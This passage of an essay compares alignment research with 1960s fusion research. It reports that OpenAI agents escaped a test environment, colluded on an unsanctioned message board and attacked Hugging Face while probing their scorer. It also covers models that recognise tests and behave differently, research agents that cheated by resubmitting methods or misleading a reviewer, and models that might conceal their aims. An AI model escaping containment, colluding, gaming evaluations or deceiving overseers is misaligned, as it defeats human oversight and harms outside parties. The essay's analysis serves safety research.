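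Optimising a score can also change what the score means. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Optimising for several at once solved this for the ten failures, which suggests that a group of measures may work for alignment where a single one would not. This is a partial answer, because someone still has to choose the measures, and researchers with different ideals would choose differently. Two of the ten failures, hallucination and concealing uncertainty, are largely matters of reliability, and someone focused on AI takeover might not welcome such improvements.

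Some researchers would rather agree on rules than on a quantity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes enforceable norms, such as registering experiments in advance and matching the strength of claims to the evidence. It turns the philosopher Nora Ammann's reflections on what counts as evidence in alignment into rules and links them to government and industry standards for managing risk. Such norms would have helped little in the dispute over T-3, where both sides followed good practice and still disagreed until they had a better instrument. They might help more in alignment, where researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence.

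### Whether the margin was large enough

On deception, the size of the automated researchers' lead depends on which methods are compared. Anthropic says the best automated method from each of several runs closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. That compares the best automated methods with all the human proposals. Anthropic also says the best automated method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether that means a fifth more or 20 percentage points, the best human proposal closed between 62 and 71 per cent of the gap, and the lead shrinks to between 14 and 20 points.

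Luck accounts for some of the lead. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The true inflation is probably smaller, since the methods did differ in quality. The people also had to submit one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The researchers see the contest as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

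Even a wider margin would not have shown which approach was best, because the contest compared researchers who were using similar tools. All the methods in the study modified a model to counter known failures, often in the same way. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own truthful answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer better responses over worse ones. The equivalent of T-3 in alignment would be something like a result from interpretability or AI control that researchers working on other approaches recognised as better than their own, on a problem they also wanted to solve.

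### Checks by other laboratories

The closest parallel to the Culham team's trip is an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August 2025. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. It also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's models on most of Anthropic's tests.

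Like Culham, each company used its own tests, and each published findings that partly favoured a competitor. But neither was trying to confirm a number that the other had announced. The two sets of tests differed, so their results could not agree or disagree as two measurements of the same temperature can. The exercise usefully found particular weaknesses, but it did not show which company's approach to alignment works better.

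A more thorough check followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved.

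Three people did that work, two from METR and one from Redwood. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and studied events from 26 June to 13 July (Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to talk to each other on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

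The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. When they noted that their material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, which METR says greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI also removed some material, but the investigators state that, apart from cases they point out, the missing parts did not affect their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

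This was closer to sending a committee to inspect the Soviet recordings than to bringing a laser. Transcripts are easier to interpret than T-3's signals were, because they show directly what the agents wrote and did, and they may have been enough to establish what had happened. They are much weaker evidence about how often a model would do the same thing again.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators already inside a company could test a model before anything goes wrong. They will resemble the Culham team only if they can use their own tests and publish what they find.

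### Copying and money

Alignment training on small models is easier to replicate than a tokamak experiment. The target models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments are free to download, and each attempt took about half an hour on one processor, so a university group could repeat the work in a few days. If the group found that the methods failed on other benchmarks, that would be independent evidence about the methods, like the evidence Princeton's first tokamak provided about T-3.

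The experiment that matters most to the companies is harder to replicate. Chen and colleagues also gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, to agents running Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, the agents found a set of some 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent. Only Anthropic has the early version, so nobody else can check the result.

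The score is also less independent than in the main experiments. It comes from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Here the agents worked to improve the Petri score, whereas in the main experiments Petri was a final test that no agent worked on. Avoiding the ten failures is also only part of what a company wants from alignment, and the researchers say the finding does not apply directly to alignment overall.

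A shortage of researchers may be a bigger obstacle for alignment than a shortage of money. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, described an earlier experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. The team wrote that alignment has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". American fusion research in 1969 had plenty of physicists but money for few machines.

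### A model that can recognise a test

A language model, unlike a plasma, can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and could behave differently as a result. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit. That figure leaves out any suspicions the model did not state.

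Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests it recognises | Misbehaviour that testers measure | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% |

Training that only made the model better at spotting tests would cut the measured rate from 17 per cent to 2 without changing anything for users. A better instrument settled the doubts about T-3, but a better behavioural test may not help if the model can recognise it too. In their work on large models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. They also suggest building tests that are hard for a model to recognise, using real examples of a failure.

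Researchers can also get around the problem by looking inside the model. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that accompany Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it is being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Interpretability might therefore play the part the laser played for T-3, because its weaknesses differ from those of behavioural tests. It still has far to go, since the field, by Sharkey's account, has no agreed definition of a feature.

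The agents that do the research can also cheat. Chen and colleagues had another model read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods (some cases fell into two categories). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

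The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked. Nothing in a fusion experiment tries to find out how the detector works. Anyone who has automated researchers work toward a shared score therefore has to protect the scorer, and the case of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shows that a company can wrongly believe it has done so.

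### Systems that nobody has built

Much of the worry about alignment concerns systems more capable than today's, and researchers cannot test methods on systems that do not exist yet. Fusion had a milder form of this problem in 1969, and physicists worked towards a reactor by fitting formulas to data from existing machines and by building experiments such as the Princeton Large Torus.

Alignment researchers have started to do something similar. Chen and colleagues checked their methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the gains held. They also propose training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the next generation's failures from what researchers knew about the last. The forecaster would serve the same purpose as Artsimovich's rules did for the tokamaks that followed T-3. Other researchers build "model organisms", small models in which they deliberately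 create a kind of misalignment to study it.

Two differences remain. Confinement changed fairly smoothly with size, so each new tokamak was usually a modest step beyond the last, but an AI model that concealed its aims until it could act on them would look fine in every generation before the one in which it acted. A failed tokamak also wastes only money and time, while researchers who worry about AI takeover think the first serious failure could be irreversible.

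Many researchers now think this fear is overstated. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". His reasons are that models improve smoothly and that no single new model will have a decisive advantage over everybody else. If he is right, alignment researchers can work as fusion researchers did, by building something, measuring it and correcting it. Otherwise, a field that has settled on a method by trial and error may learn too late that the method stops working. Whether he is right probably matters more than any dispute over Kuhn in deciding if the field should settle, because it determines how far researchers can rely on a success with today's models.

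### Settling soon or keeping rivals

The case for settling soon is that researchers who share tests can build on each other's results, and that automated researchers can work only on problems somebody has turned into a score. Chen and colleagues found benefits from sharing on a small scale. On sycophancy, agents that could read each other's results closed 23 per cent of the gap, while isolated agents closed 17 per cent. Removing the shared literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29 per cent to 21. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction agrees with the objection to Zollman's model that sharing does little harm when researchers can quickly tell good methods from bad ones by experiment.

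That condition does not hold across the whole field. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and some may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. In research on these failures, a few noisy results shared widely could persuade everybody to drop a good idea, as in the hard version of Zollman's problem. If most researchers moved to failures that benchmarks can measure, there would also be fewer people left who might learn to measure the others.

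Cheap automated labour strengthens the case for pursuing several approaches. By Kitcher's formula, if one approach is ten times as promising as another and k is 0.05, a field of 40 researchers should put everyone on the better one. A field of 200 should put about 77 on the less promising one, because by then extra people would add little to the better one. If agents count as workers, alignment could soon have far more than 200. The figures for promise are guesses, and Kitcher's model assumes that the approaches respond equally well to extra effort. That is doubtful, because agents are much better at improving a training method than at finding the definitions needed in agent foundations.

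Agents also do not spread out across methods on their own. Most adopted the method that the literature already favoured, so the method with the most papers today would attract the most automated work tomorrow. This is the same process as Arthur's increasing returns, but faster. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not improve their results. Requiring novelty had a mixed effect. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judging model rated sufficiently new, performance on the targeted benchmarks was as good or better for both failures they tried. In the independent Petri audit, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

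Fusion researchers agreed on standards for judging machines before they favoured one design. As a compromise, alignment researchers could try to agree on tests first and leave the choice of approach open for longer. The tests could include some that models cannot easily recognise and that no company controls. Researchers would have to keep replacing the tests as models learned to pass them, a problem that does not arise when measuring temperature.
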